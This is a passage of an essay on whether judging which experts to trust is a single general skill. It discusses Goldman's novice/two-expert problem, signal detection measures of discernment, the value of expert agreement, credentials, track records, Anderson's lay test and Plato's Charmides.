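# Is Knowing Which Experts to Trust a Single Skill?

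## What it would mean for judging experts to be one skill

Judging experts means deciding whom to believe in a field that one cannot assess for oneself. Everyone has to do it, because most of what a person believes about medicine, the economy or the safety of bridges comes from people who have studied those things, and no one has time to check it all. Philosophers have worried about the problem since Plato, who asked in the *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender, and psychologists have more recently tried to measure how well people do it. Some people seem to choose better than others, but it is much less clear whether they have one skill that serves them in every field, several skills, or only some knowledge of particular fields and luck in whom they already trust.

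Suppose Joan, a retired bus driver, has three decisions to make in one month. One surgeon wants to fuse two vertebrae in her lower back, and another tells her to try physiotherapy for a year. She has to decide whether to fix her mortgage rate, and one economist she reads expects interest rates to rise while another expects them to fall. Two engineers have looked at a crack in the back wall of her house and disagree about whether the foundations need work. Joan can't read a scan, build a forecast or calculate a load, but each time she sides with the person who turns out to be better informed.

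Joan's perfect month is weak evidence of a skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each decision would do as well one time in eight. Her success may also have come from knowing more about backs than about walls, or from having a sister who is an engineer, rather than from a general skill at judging experts.

Joan lacks the knowledge to settle questions in any of these fields herself, which makes her a layperson, or what philosophers often call a "novice". The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called her predicament the novice/two-expert problem. A layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, without first becoming an expert and without any opinions of her own about the field that she trusts enough to use. For Goldman, an expert knows far more truths in a field than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. Knowing more than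 most people is not enough, because where nearly everyone has many false beliefs, a person who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. A reputed expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly, and Joan can tell only who has that reputation.

Joan defers to a surgeon when she adopts the surgeon's belief, or moves towards it, because the surgeon holds it. Philosophers disagree about how far she should defer. Grundmann, in *Experts*, argues that a layperson who has identified an expert should adopt the expert's judgement and set aside her own reasons. According to Grundmann, Jennifer Lackey thinks of experts as advisers, whose word carries great weight but does not cancel the layperson's other reasons.

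Definitions of expertise also differ. Watson's *Expertise* requires deep understanding, usually including how and why a field's claims came to be accepted. Grundmann objects that this excludes the mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped solutions he could not prove. Grundmann also rejects definitions that require only true belief or knowledge. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get the answer to any question by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max has many true beliefs but is not an expert, so Grundmann requires an expert to have more of the field's evidence than most people and to reason better from it. Max could be a layperson who has solved Joan's problem or one who was lucky in his friends, and an observer could not tell which.

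### Three claims under one name

The claim that judging experts is a single skill could mean three things, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. It could mean that the same ways of telling good sources from bad ones work in every field. It could mean that one mental ability makes some people better at judging experts in every field. Or it could mean that a practice learned in one field carries over to others.

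Judging experts could be one skill in the sense that the same rules work in every field. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use, including the experts' past record and their stake in the answer. Even if these worked as well on engineers as on surgeons, some people would not necessarily have a gift for using them, since everyone might use them equally well. Practice in one field might also not carry over to another. Someone trained to check up on doctors might never think of checking up on economists.

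A researcher could test the claim about rules without studying laypeople, by measuring how well one sign separates the experts who proved right from those who proved wrong in each of many fields. Grundmann gives a reason to expect uneven results. A track record (a source's past claims that someone has since checked) helps in some fields but not in others. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of a comet by looking up on the right night, but history, mathematics and philosophy offer no predictions of that kind.

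Judging experts could be a single ability even if every field has its own signs of a good expert. Perhaps it helps to ask surgeons how often they do the operation, and to check economists' old forecasts. A quick learner might work out the right signs in each field and so judge experts well in all of them, even if no rule held across fields and her practice with surgeons taught her nothing about economists. To test for this ability, researchers would need to have the same people judge experts in several fields where the researchers know the answers, and see whether those who do well in one field do well in the rest. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the good judges simply knew more about each subject.

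Testing whether training carries over from one field to another requires an experiment that assigns people at random to training in one field and then tests them in a field the training didn't cover. A survey that finds the same people doing well in several fields isn't enough, because that result could come from a general ability or from a good habit that some people picked up and others didn't. If a course used medical examples to teach people to find out who pays a source, and everyone who took it got better at judging financial advice by the same amount, the practice would have carried over. But the rule may still be useless in a field where nobody has money at stake, and because everyone improved equally, people's results in medicine and finance could be as unrelated as they were before.

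### Trustfulness and discernment

Any such study needs a measure of how well people judge experts, and the obvious measures are misleading. Discernment is the ability to trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. General trustfulness is how much a person trusts sources overall. Suppose two people, A and B, each judge a large number of experts, some sound and some unsound. A trusts 90% of the sound experts and 80% of the unsound ones. B trusts 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A study that used only sound experts would make A look like a much better judge, even though A trusts nearly everyone and B is better at telling sound experts from unsound ones.

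Psychologists pull the two qualities apart with signal detection theory, which they first used in studies of perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. Imagine that each expert makes an impression of soundness on A, somewhere on an inner scale. Sound experts make a stronger impression on average, but both groups vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. A trusts every expert whose impression passes a certain cut-off. The share of sound experts who pass is the hit rate, and the share of unsound experts who pass is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates together. The only way to get more hits with fewer false alarms is to have curves that overlap less, and the distance between their peaks, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity index d′:

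d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The difference is 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44, for A and 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, for B, so A is more trusting but discerns less.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound experts trusted | 90% | 60% |
| Unsound experts trusted | 80% | 20% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.44 | 1.09 |
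| Lean (c; below zero is towards trust) | −1.06 | 0.29 |
| Picks the sound expert from a mixed pair | 62% | 78% |
| Verdicts right if half of all experts are sound | 55% | 70% |
| Verdicts right if nine in ten are sound | 83% | 62% |

The lean, c, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, and it measures where the cut-off lies. The figures for pairs are d′ divided by the square root of two, then converted back into a proportion. They best match Joan's situation because she has to choose between two surgeons rather than pass or fail one.

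In the bottom row, where nine in ten experts are sound, A is right more often than B because A believes almost everyone. They are right equally often when two thirds of the experts are sound. So a person like A who lives among competent and honest professionals will do well in field after field with little discernment in any of them. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't remove the effect of A's lean toward trust. Someone with A's d′ and no lean either way would trust 58.7% of sound experts and 41.3% of unsound ones, a gap of 17 points, compared with 10 for A. Even d′ is unaffected by the lean only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as particularly doubtful.

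This confusion can arise in real data. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgements of true and false news headlines by 11,561 people in US studies. People with more education called more of the headlines true, which made them more accurate on the true ones and less accurate on the false ones. They were not credibly better at telling the two apart. If the studies had shown only true headlines, more educated people would have seemed more skilled at judging news.

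Suspicion can be mistaken for good judgment just as easily. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of experiments on Bad News, an online game meant to help players spot false news. In all but two cases, the game made players more likely to call news false without making them better at telling false news from true.

Trust in science as a whole has a similar weakness. In *Misplaced trust*, O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four experiments in which online samples of Americans read false articles. Some articles falsely claimed that the US government had made a "Valza Virus", which the researchers had invented, in a laboratory and covered it up. Some versions cited scientists at prominent universities and others cited activists. Participants who trusted science were more likely to believe and pass on the false claims when the articles cited scientists. In the last experiment,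 reminding participants of the value of critical evaluation lowered belief, but reminding them of the value of trusting science did not. Because every article was false, we can't tell whether the first reminder made people more discerning or only more suspicious.

Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998) had people read stories and predict whether a character would do the trustworthy thing. With no other information, high trusters expected better of the character than low trusters did. Given a bad sign, high trusters lowered their estimates more steeply, though perhaps partly because they started higher. A person can apparently be both trusting and alert, and A and B are only one pair of possible people.

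Trusting experts to the same degree in every field is not evidence of skill at judging them. If a study presents only sound doctors, economists and engineers, a trusting person will score higher than a sceptical one in all three fields just by being more trusting. Something similar happens in lie detection. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analysed more than 45,000 judgements of whether a speaker was lying. Differences between the judges explained 12% of the variance in whether they believed the speaker and 46% of the variance in their confidence, but less than 0.01% of the variance in their accuracy. Choosing an expert is a different task, because people can look up credentials and past work, but a study of it would still have to rule out the possibility that people differ consistently in how much they trust experts and hardly at all in how accurately they judge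 them.

### Confidence, and what the fields might share

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If the experts whom Joan is 80% sure of prove right 80% of the time, she is well calibrated, at least at that level of confidence. This is not the same as discernment. Suppose B, who picks the sound expert from 78% of pairs, feels 95% sure every time. B is discerning and overconfident. A picks correctly from 62% of pairs, and if A claims no more than that, A is perfectly calibrated and still the worse judge. A related split appears in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, which measured discernment separately from people's insight into their own accuracy: Democrats had more of the former and no more of the latter. (Goldman notes that the philosopher Philip Kitcher uses "calibration" for something else, a scientist's checking of colleagues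 against the scientist's own opinions, which is just what a layperson can't do.)

Calibrated deference means trusting each source as much as its reliability warrants. Joan would have it if she relied heavily on a surgeon who is nearly always right and only slightly on an economist whose forecasts barely beat chance.

With a d′ for every person in every field, researchers could look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. The familiar example is from intelligence testing, and some people suspect that there is a similar factor for being right in general. Such a factor would summarise the correlations between tests, but it would not prove that they have a single mental cause.

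The nearest model for such a study is Schlegel, Boone and Hall's (2017) *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, which examined whether accuracy about other people's emotions, intentions, traits and truthfulness is one skill or many. Across 622 correlations between pairs of tests, from 13,683 participants, the overall correlation was 0.19. If the scores follow bell curves, then of 100 people who beat the median on one test, about 56 would beat it on another, compared with 50 by chance. Unreliable tests lower correlations, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than that. Tests that measured similar things by similar methods correlated more strongly than the rest, which suggests clusters of ability. If choosing experts followed the same pattern, Joan's success with surgeons would be a fair guide to her success with dentists but a poor one for engineers.

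## The view that the same signs reveal an expert in any field

If good surgeons, good economists and good engineers all showed the same signs of expertise, Joan might not need any special gift for judging people. She could learn the signs once and use them for the rest of her life. Philosophers who defend something like this view usually start from Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Goldman reached a mixed conclusion, and he never claimed that all five work equally well in every field. But none of the five kinds is specific to one field, so it is natural to try them in all fields.

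Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind. Hardwig was right that Joan lacks the surgeon's reasons for wanting to fuse her vertebrae, but Goldman replied that she might have her own reasons for thinking that one surgeon's reasons are better than the other's. Her reasons would be about the surgeons themselves: how they argue, who agrees with them, who certified them, what they stand to gain and how often they have been right.

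### Performance in debate

Suppose Joan gets both surgeons into one room. Goldman divides what they say into esoteric statements, which only someone with the field's knowledge can check, and exoteric statements, which anyone can check. Joan can check a remark about what a surgeon told her in March, but not one about the state of a disc on her scan. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion.

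Joan can still watch how the argument goes. Perhaps the surgeon who recommends physiotherapy has an answer to every point in favour of the operation, while the surgeon who wants to operate never answers the points against operating. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He thinks Joan may take it as a sign of greater expertise, because the most likely explanation for always having an answer is knowing the subject. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have that too.

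Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a good coach would also train a witness to meet every objection with a confident reply, whether or not the reply had any substance. Joan would not notice an empty reply, because she can't judge the content.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks less of the listener. She tells laypeople to watch for "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim while ignoring a public refutation of it. In her example, a man who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern toothed whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no such fossils. A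 listener can tell that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist without knowing anything about whales.

Anderson admits that the man could have passed her test by saying that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. That claim is false, but it has the form of an answer. So her test catches people who don't bother to make up a reply. It is useful for ruling out the worst sources, but not much help in choosing between two surgeons who can both give plausible answers.

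### How much agreement is worth

Joan could also ask more surgeons. If nine out of ten advise against the operation, it usually makes sense to side with them. But how much their agreement should count depends on how they came to agree, and Goldman used probability theory to show why.

Let H be the claim that the operation would not help. Before Joan asks anyone, she thinks H is as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. When a surgeon tells her that H is true, she should multiply her odds by the probability that the surgeon would say so if H were true, divided by the probability that the surgeon would say so if H were false. If the surgeon is right 70% of the time whether or not H is true, Joan multiplies her odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, which raises her probability for H from 50% to 70%. If an equally good surgeon examines her back independently and agrees, Joan multiplies by 2.33 again, which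 brings her odds to 5.44 to 1 and her probability to 84%.

For any two experts X and Y who both believe H, the multiplier is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)]

The right-hand fraction measures what Y adds. If Y treats X as a guru and believes whatever X believes, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if he agrees with X only 40% of the time but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, since 0.4 / 0.4 is also 1. To add something, Y must be more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong than when X is right, perhaps because he ran his own tests or checked X's reasons for mistakes.

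| Who tells Joan that the operation won't help | Her odds multiply by | Her confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One surgeon who is right 70% of the time | 2.33 | 70% |
| The same surgeon and a colleague who always echoes her | 2.33 | 70% |
| The same surgeon and a colleague who echoes her half the time and otherwise judges independently | 3.05 | 75% |
| The same surgeon and an equally good colleague who judges independently | 5.44 | 84% |

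A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If two independent surgeons advise against the operation and ten surgeons who all echo one leader advise in favour, Joan should be about 70% confident that the two are right. Goldman's own example is creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a layperson to believe the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their movement's leaders.

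Opinions can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anybody. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines Dawn, who tells the sex of chickens by watching how they move their heads. Millions of other people go by how the chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, while the millions all say it is male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two about equally likely, because the millions are all applying one method, which has either worked on this chicken or failed. By his test, if knowing one person's opinion would let Joan predict another's with certainty, she should count the two as one. Joan can sometimes apply this test without expertise in the field. Two surgeons who follow the same written guideline will probably tell her the same thing, and she can find out whether they follow it without knowing any surgery.

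### Can a copied opinion count?

The philosopher David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion which depends wholly on another adds nothing to it. He argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an assumption Goldman isn't entitled to make, and that Goldman's examples of gurus and rumours don't support it. Coady defends, with qualifications, the ordinary practice of going by how many experts hold each view. Alves and Posselt survey the dispute in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*.

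Jennifer Lackey, in an argument Barnett discusses, shows how a copied opinion might count as evidence. Some followers will copy anyone, but others first judge whether a source is reliable. When a follower of the second kind agrees with a surgeon, Joan learns that someone has vetted the surgeon and was satisfied.

Suppose Joan's surgeon is either excellent, and right 90% of the time, or hopeless, and right 50% of the time, and Joan thinks the two equally likely. On average the surgeon is right 70% of the time, so her opinion alone multiplies Joan's odds by 2.33, as before. Joan's neighbour knows no surgery, but he is a good judge of surgeons. He approves of 80% of the excellent ones and only 20% of the hopeless ones, and he believes whatever an approved surgeon tells him. If he adopts this surgeon's opinion, Joan should become 80% confident that the surgeon is excellent. The multiplier then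 nearly doubles, from 2.33 to 4.56, even though the neighbour has formed no view of his own about backs.

Coady is therefore right that a copied opinion can be evidence. This does not refute Goldman's formula, which gives the same answer. The neighbour follows the surgeon in 59% of the cases where she is right and 30% of the cases where she is wrong, so the right-hand fraction is well above 1. It would be a mistake to conclude that he adds nothing just because he only copied her.

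Careful followers, however many the surgeon has, can also at most convince Joan that the surgeon is excellent, which would make the multiplier 9. Agreement among three independent surgeons who are each right 70% of the time gives a multiplier of 12.7. Later followers add nothing if they chose the surgeon only because she already had a following, which economists call an information cascade.

Joan rarely knows which of these situations she is in. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may assume experts are independent until she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because the same third person so often influences people who work in the same field. Goldman seems to be right. Near-unanimity in a field is still good evidence, since it would take a great deal of copying to make it worthless, but a split of six to four should hardly change Joan's mind.

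### Credentials and interests

When Joan looks at the diploma on a surgeon's wall, she is again relying on other experts. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the people who awarded it were satisfied that the trainee had mastered the methods and knew the basic facts that they accept. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the people who award it. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who attacked the mental health professions for having many credentials with very doubtful expertise behind them.

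Guerrero lists several ways of faking a credential. People can set up an institution that awards sham ones. A rating service can call everyone excellent, or everyone who pays. Industries have founded "peer-reviewed" journals to bolster researchers who take the line they prefer. Someone with a real doctorate can also speak on a neighbouring subject that outsiders can't tell apart from her own. (How much weight people actually give to credentials when politics is involved is a separate question.)

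Interests are easier for Joan to discover. If all she knows about two experts is that one has a reason to mislead her and the other doesn't, she should trust the second. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Still, a reader who knows that a company paid for a study should infer little from a lack of criticism but a good deal from an unfavourable conclusion. Similarly, Joan can give extra weight to a surgeon's advice against an operation he would have charged for.

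Knowing experts' interests helps less when every available expert has the same one. Every mechanic earns money from repairs and every politician wants votes, so people often learn nothing new from a disclosure. Guerrero adds that experts also want to make a name for themselves or keep their influence, and disclosures leave these motives out. A whole discipline may also share a bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. That bias would make both the field's consensus and its credentials less reliable, so Joan would be wrong to count them as two separate reasons for trust.

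Guerrero thinks philosophers have underestimated how common such situations are. They tend to take a stranger giving directions as the typical case of learning from someone's word. He thinks we deal at least as often with someone like a salesman, who knows more than we do, knows that we know less, and wants something from us. Guerrero argues that if we do nothing to check up on such a person, we don't gain knowledge even when he tells us the truth, because we could easily have met a liar and believed him too.

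He also separates four questions that are easy to confuse. Joan may want to know whether a surgeon is an expert at all, whether he is more of an expert than his rival, whether he sincerely believes what he tells her, and whether this particular advice is likely to be right. A medical licence helps her judge whether he is an expert, but hardly helps her judge whether he is sincere. Someone who relies on one sign for all four questions will misjudge experts who are competent but dishonest.

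One remedy is to give experts a stake in being right. Guerrero recalls a story about the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail. The officials were on a flight as the new year began, so a passenger who knew this had no need to assess their credentials or honesty. But this remedy works only where outsiders can see whether the expert was right.

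### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence for whether to trust them. But the layperson seems unable to use it, because checking the expert's past answers requires knowing the right ones.

Goldman's solution is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. For example, when he was writing in 2000, an ordinary person could only have guessed whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer makes many such claims while they are still esoteric and keeps being right, laypeople can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they don't understand what it is.

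Repairs work in the same way. Joan can't say what would mend her boiler, but she can tell afterwards whether the house is warm. Luck is often an implausible explanation for these successes, as when a doctor finds the one medicine that helps among tens of thousands, or when someone lands a spaceship on the moon.

Track records can also support the other signs. Once laypeople have seen from results that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust those whom these experts trained or recommend. A diploma is then some evidence of expertise because it can be traced back, perhaps through several generations of teachers, to someone whose success outsiders could see. This is the most convincing part of Goldman's case, but it means that his method will be weakest in fields where outsiders can never check a result.

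Even where they can, the record is often missing. Goldman notes that a juror can't investigate the rival witnesses. Joan might judge a mechanic well if ten of her friends have used him for years, but for most experts, Guerrero says, the information she can find is patchy and often comes from the expert's own efforts to look good. He proposes a public database of each expert's successes and failures, along with any evidence of dishonesty, such as faked data or opinions for hire. Courts and journalists could then draw experts from it at random, which would stop them from picking whoever suited their case. Somebody neutral would have to run the database and keep its records honest, which he admits would be hard.

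Short records also depend heavily on luck. Suppose thirty people who know nothing about the economy each make five predictions by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets all five right is 61%. An expert who is right 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting all five right.

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer model to show that luck of this kind can do lasting damage. In it, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin in every round, and everyone can see how well everyone else's beliefs have predicted the tosses so far. Some scientists reason from the evidence more accurately than others. When they rate each other by these records but form their beliefs alone, the scientists with the highest standing soon tend to have the most accurate beliefs. Huang then let them also move their beliefs towards those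 of the top scorers. Averaged over 600 runs, this made the community less accurate and made a scientist's standing a much poorer guide to whether her beliefs were accurate.

Huang's explanation is that the first high scorers are often just lucky. Others shift their beliefs towards theirs and pick up their errors, and soon everybody's beliefs are so similar that their records no longer show who reasons well. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty tosses before listening to anyone, and less when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang doubts that either method is practical, because many fields produce few results to wait for and no scientist has much reason to listen to poor performers.

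Joan's scorekeeping doesn't change what surgeons believe, so the model gives her no reason to ignore the results she can see, but it does give her reason to be cautious about fame. Goldman's route from track records to credentials assumes that experts can pick out the best among themselves, and in Huang's model they do this badly even with perfect information. But Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to consult and the most reliable ones end up guiding the rest. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the science.

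### Anderson's test

Anderson makes the boldest claim about what laypeople can do with such signs. Citizens of a democracy have to decide on policies that depend on science they can't assess. She thinks this is acceptable because they have a second-order capacity to judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She assumes they need only a high-school education and the ability to search the Web.

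In her account, a layperson makes three judgements about anyone who makes a scientific claim. To judge expertise, she ranks people from laypeople, through people with science degrees and scientists from other fields, to those who publish in the field and those who lead it. To judge honesty, she looks for conflicts of interest, misleading quotations and false accusations against opponents. To judge whether someone responds to evidence, she looks for dialogic irrationality, avoidance of peer review and support for theories that the public knows to be baseless. She then checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using surveys, literature reviews and statements by scientific academies.

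Anderson tested this on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and pages prominently linked from them. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who were actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures, but only 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher among them.

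So the information was available, and in this case the signs pointed the right way. But Anderson is a professional philosopher, and she did not have ordinary people carry out the search. Climate change is also about the easiest case, because nearly all the experts agree. Where experts have not reached a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement. That may be fine for a voter, but Joan has to do something about the crack in her wall even though her two engineers disagree.

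Anderson herself reports that many Americans were not using this capacity. The share who believed that most scientists think the world is warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She distinguishes having the capacity from being disposed to use it, and she blames the failure on misleading news reports, political segregation and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten their values. The distinction is fair, but it makes her claim harder to test. If half the public gets such an easy question wrong, it isn't obvious how someone who has the capacity but never uses it differs from someone who lacks it.

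Johnny Brennan (2020) thinks that Anderson's criteria are much harder to use than she supposes. The people who need them most already hold a wrong opinion, and they are the least likely to apply the criteria correctly because they lack relevant knowledge and resist correction. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) describes how Brennan draws on research into metacognition, people's thinking about their own thinking, to make the criteria more reliable. He wants laypeople to assess themselves as they assess experts. Before Joan decides that the surgeon who wants to operate is biased, she might ask whether she is just afraid of the operation and how good her hunches about doctors have been. Brennan is only cautiously optimistic. A person who does not notice her bias about surgeons could easily miss it when she examines herself, although a habit of asking such questions might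 help some people.

### Markers for every field

The most explicit argument for signs that work in any field comes from a guide written for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. They often have to hire someone or fund research in a subject they know little about. The argument starts from a puzzle modelled on one of Plato's. The puzzle's premise is that if you are not an expert in a field, you can't tell on your own who is. It follows that a non-expert can't identify the experts. The reply is that the premise is false if there are domain-general markers, signs of expertise that a person can recognise in any field without being an expert in it.

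The guide proposes four markers of an expert: she processes information in ways that other people don't, regularly works with the right kind of information, gets feedback on whether her judgements are correct, and has spent enough time on all this. Suppose you use the feedback marker to choose between two piano teachers. Ned has won many awards and has often played at Carnegie Hall, but he judges his teaching only by whether his pupils improve over the years, which they might have done without him. Megan is a weaker pianist, but she times how fast her pupils can play a chord on sight and marks all their mistakes on the sheet music to see where they cluster. By the guide's markers, Megan is the better choice, and someone who can't read music could follow the reasoning.

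This explains why signs might carry over from one field to another. Pianists and car mechanics both learn from quick and accurate feedback, so an outsider can ask either of them about it. Joan can now ask her economists what they do when a forecast turns out wrong, a question she wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

But the guide offers its markers as necessary for expertise and explicitly not as sufficient. Even if they are necessary, Joan can use them only to reject candidates, and two surgeons who have both had years of practice and feedback will both pass. She may also need some knowledge of the field to judge whether the feedback was of the right kind. The guide supports the markers with experience of hiring and invented examples in which the reader already knows who the expert is. Its author also withheld a second method because candidates could game it more easily. If a sign loses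 its value once candidates know about it, teaching it to all laypeople would defeat its purpose, because candidates would learn it too.

### What has to be true

The view holds only if the signs are valid in most fields, even after some people have learned to fake them. Philosophers can give reasons to expect this, as Goldman does, but only measurement can settle it, for example by checking whether the people with the highest status in a field are the most accurate. The signs don't have to be equally strong in every field. Joan could judge historians without track records if she had another sign to rely on.

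Laypeople also have to be able to read the signs. *The emergent basis of expert trust* notes that Goldman's strategies depend on background information that he accepts a layperson will not always have. Neil Levy goes further in *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* and argues that using the criteria well enough to escape scepticism would take genuine expertise.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo complain that Goldman and his successors assume that laypeople are competent and unbiased. They compare Goldman's list of signs with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people decide whether to believe what others tell them. According to Mercier, people already pay attention to whether a source has been right before, whether most others agree and whether the source's incentives match their own, which is close to what Goldman recommends. But when Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo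 wrote in 2023, there was no systematic account of how laypeople choose between experts. If Mercier is right, Joan and nearly everyone else already use most of these signs, so she doesn't need to learn them. That would leave unexplained why some people choose experts better than others.

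## The view that only an expert can recognise an expert

One possible explanation is that people choose experts well only in fields they already know something about. If so, Joan has no general skill to learn, and she would have to learn some surgery to get better at choosing surgeons. The classic argument for this view is about 2,400 years old.

### Socrates and the pretend doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias try to work out what temperance is. Critias suggests that it is a special kind of knowledge. A doctor knows about health and a builder about houses, but a temperate person knows about knowledge itself. Such a person could tell what he and other people really know and what they only think they know.

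This would be exactly the general skill that Joan wants. Socrates agrees that it would be a great benefit, because people could hand every task to someone who knew how to do it, and households and cities would run without mistakes. But he argues that a knowledge of knowledge couldn't do this:

1. Suppose there is a knowledge of knowledge, and someone has it without having any other kind.
2. He can tell that another man knows something, but not what the man knows. People recognise health through medicine and harmony through music, and he has learned neither.
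3. What sets medicine apart from other kinds of knowledge is its subject, health and disease.
4. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one therefore has to test whether he speaks truly and acts rightly in matters of health and disease.
5. Nobody can test that without medical knowledge.
6. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and the same goes for every other field.

Goldman has to reject part of this argument. Most of his signs conflict with step 4, because they let Joan learn about a surgeon's competence from his colleagues, his interests or his way of handling objections, without testing anything he says about backs. Track records conflict with step 5, because anyone can see whether a patient is walking again or an eclipse has arrived on time. A defender of Socrates could answer that many bad backs heal on their own, so a patient's recovery doesn't prove that the doctor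 acted rightly. That is a good reason not to rely on one recovery, but a weaker objection to comparing hundreds.

Near the end of the argument, Plato has Socrates allow the general skill a smaller role. Someone who had it would learn other subjects more easily and be better at examining people about the subjects he had learned. So two people who knew the same amount of medicine could differ in how well they judged doctors, but neither would be any good at judging builders without learning building too.

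### Trust that is partly blind

John Hardwig, whose view of lay trust Goldman was answering, reached a similar conclusion about modern laypeople. He argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe an expert without having any evidence for what the expert says. A patient can rationally believe what her surgeon says if she has good reasons to think the surgeon has good reasons for believing it.

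Hardwig thought that such reasons don't take a layperson very far. By asking the right questions, Joan might catch only a few of the more obvious quacks. To find out whether her doctor was incompetent, she would usually have to know what doctors know. She could ask her family doctor which surgeons are good, but then she would be relying on the family doctor. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig said, she must either suspend belief or decide on a basis that isn't rational. He still didn't want her to make her own diagnosis, because even the lesser of two experts knows more than she does.

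In a later paper, Hardwig wrote that this trust must be "at least partially blind", and Goldman points out that he soon dropped the word "partially". The word matters because in 1985 Hardwig had allowed laypeople to reject an expert who was biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. He thought these faults should matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the arguments whatever the motives behind them. So Hardwig and Goldman are closer than the word "blind" suggests. Both let Joan consider the surgeon's motives, and they disagree mainly about how much she can find out about his competence.

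According to Hardwig, scientists are often laypeople within their own fields. He describes an article on a physics experiment whose 99 authors had searched about 300,000 recorded events for the 47 they needed. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. If people could recognise only experts whose work they could check themselves, these physicists couldn't have chosen their own colleagues.

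Kitcher's account of calibration, which Goldman summarises, explains how scientists judge one another's expertise. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she grades someone using the opinions of colleagues she has already graded, so she still starts from her own opinions about the field.

A calculation shows how much direct calibration depends on what the judge knows. Suppose a sound expert answers about 90% of the yes-or-no questions in a field correctly, while a quack guesses. A judge answers ten questions herself and picks whichever of the two agrees with her more often, tossing a coin if they tie. Assume that everyone's mistakes are independent.

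| How often the judge herself is right | How often the sound expert agrees with her | How often the quack agrees with her | Her chance of picking the sound expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 66% | 50% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% | 24% |

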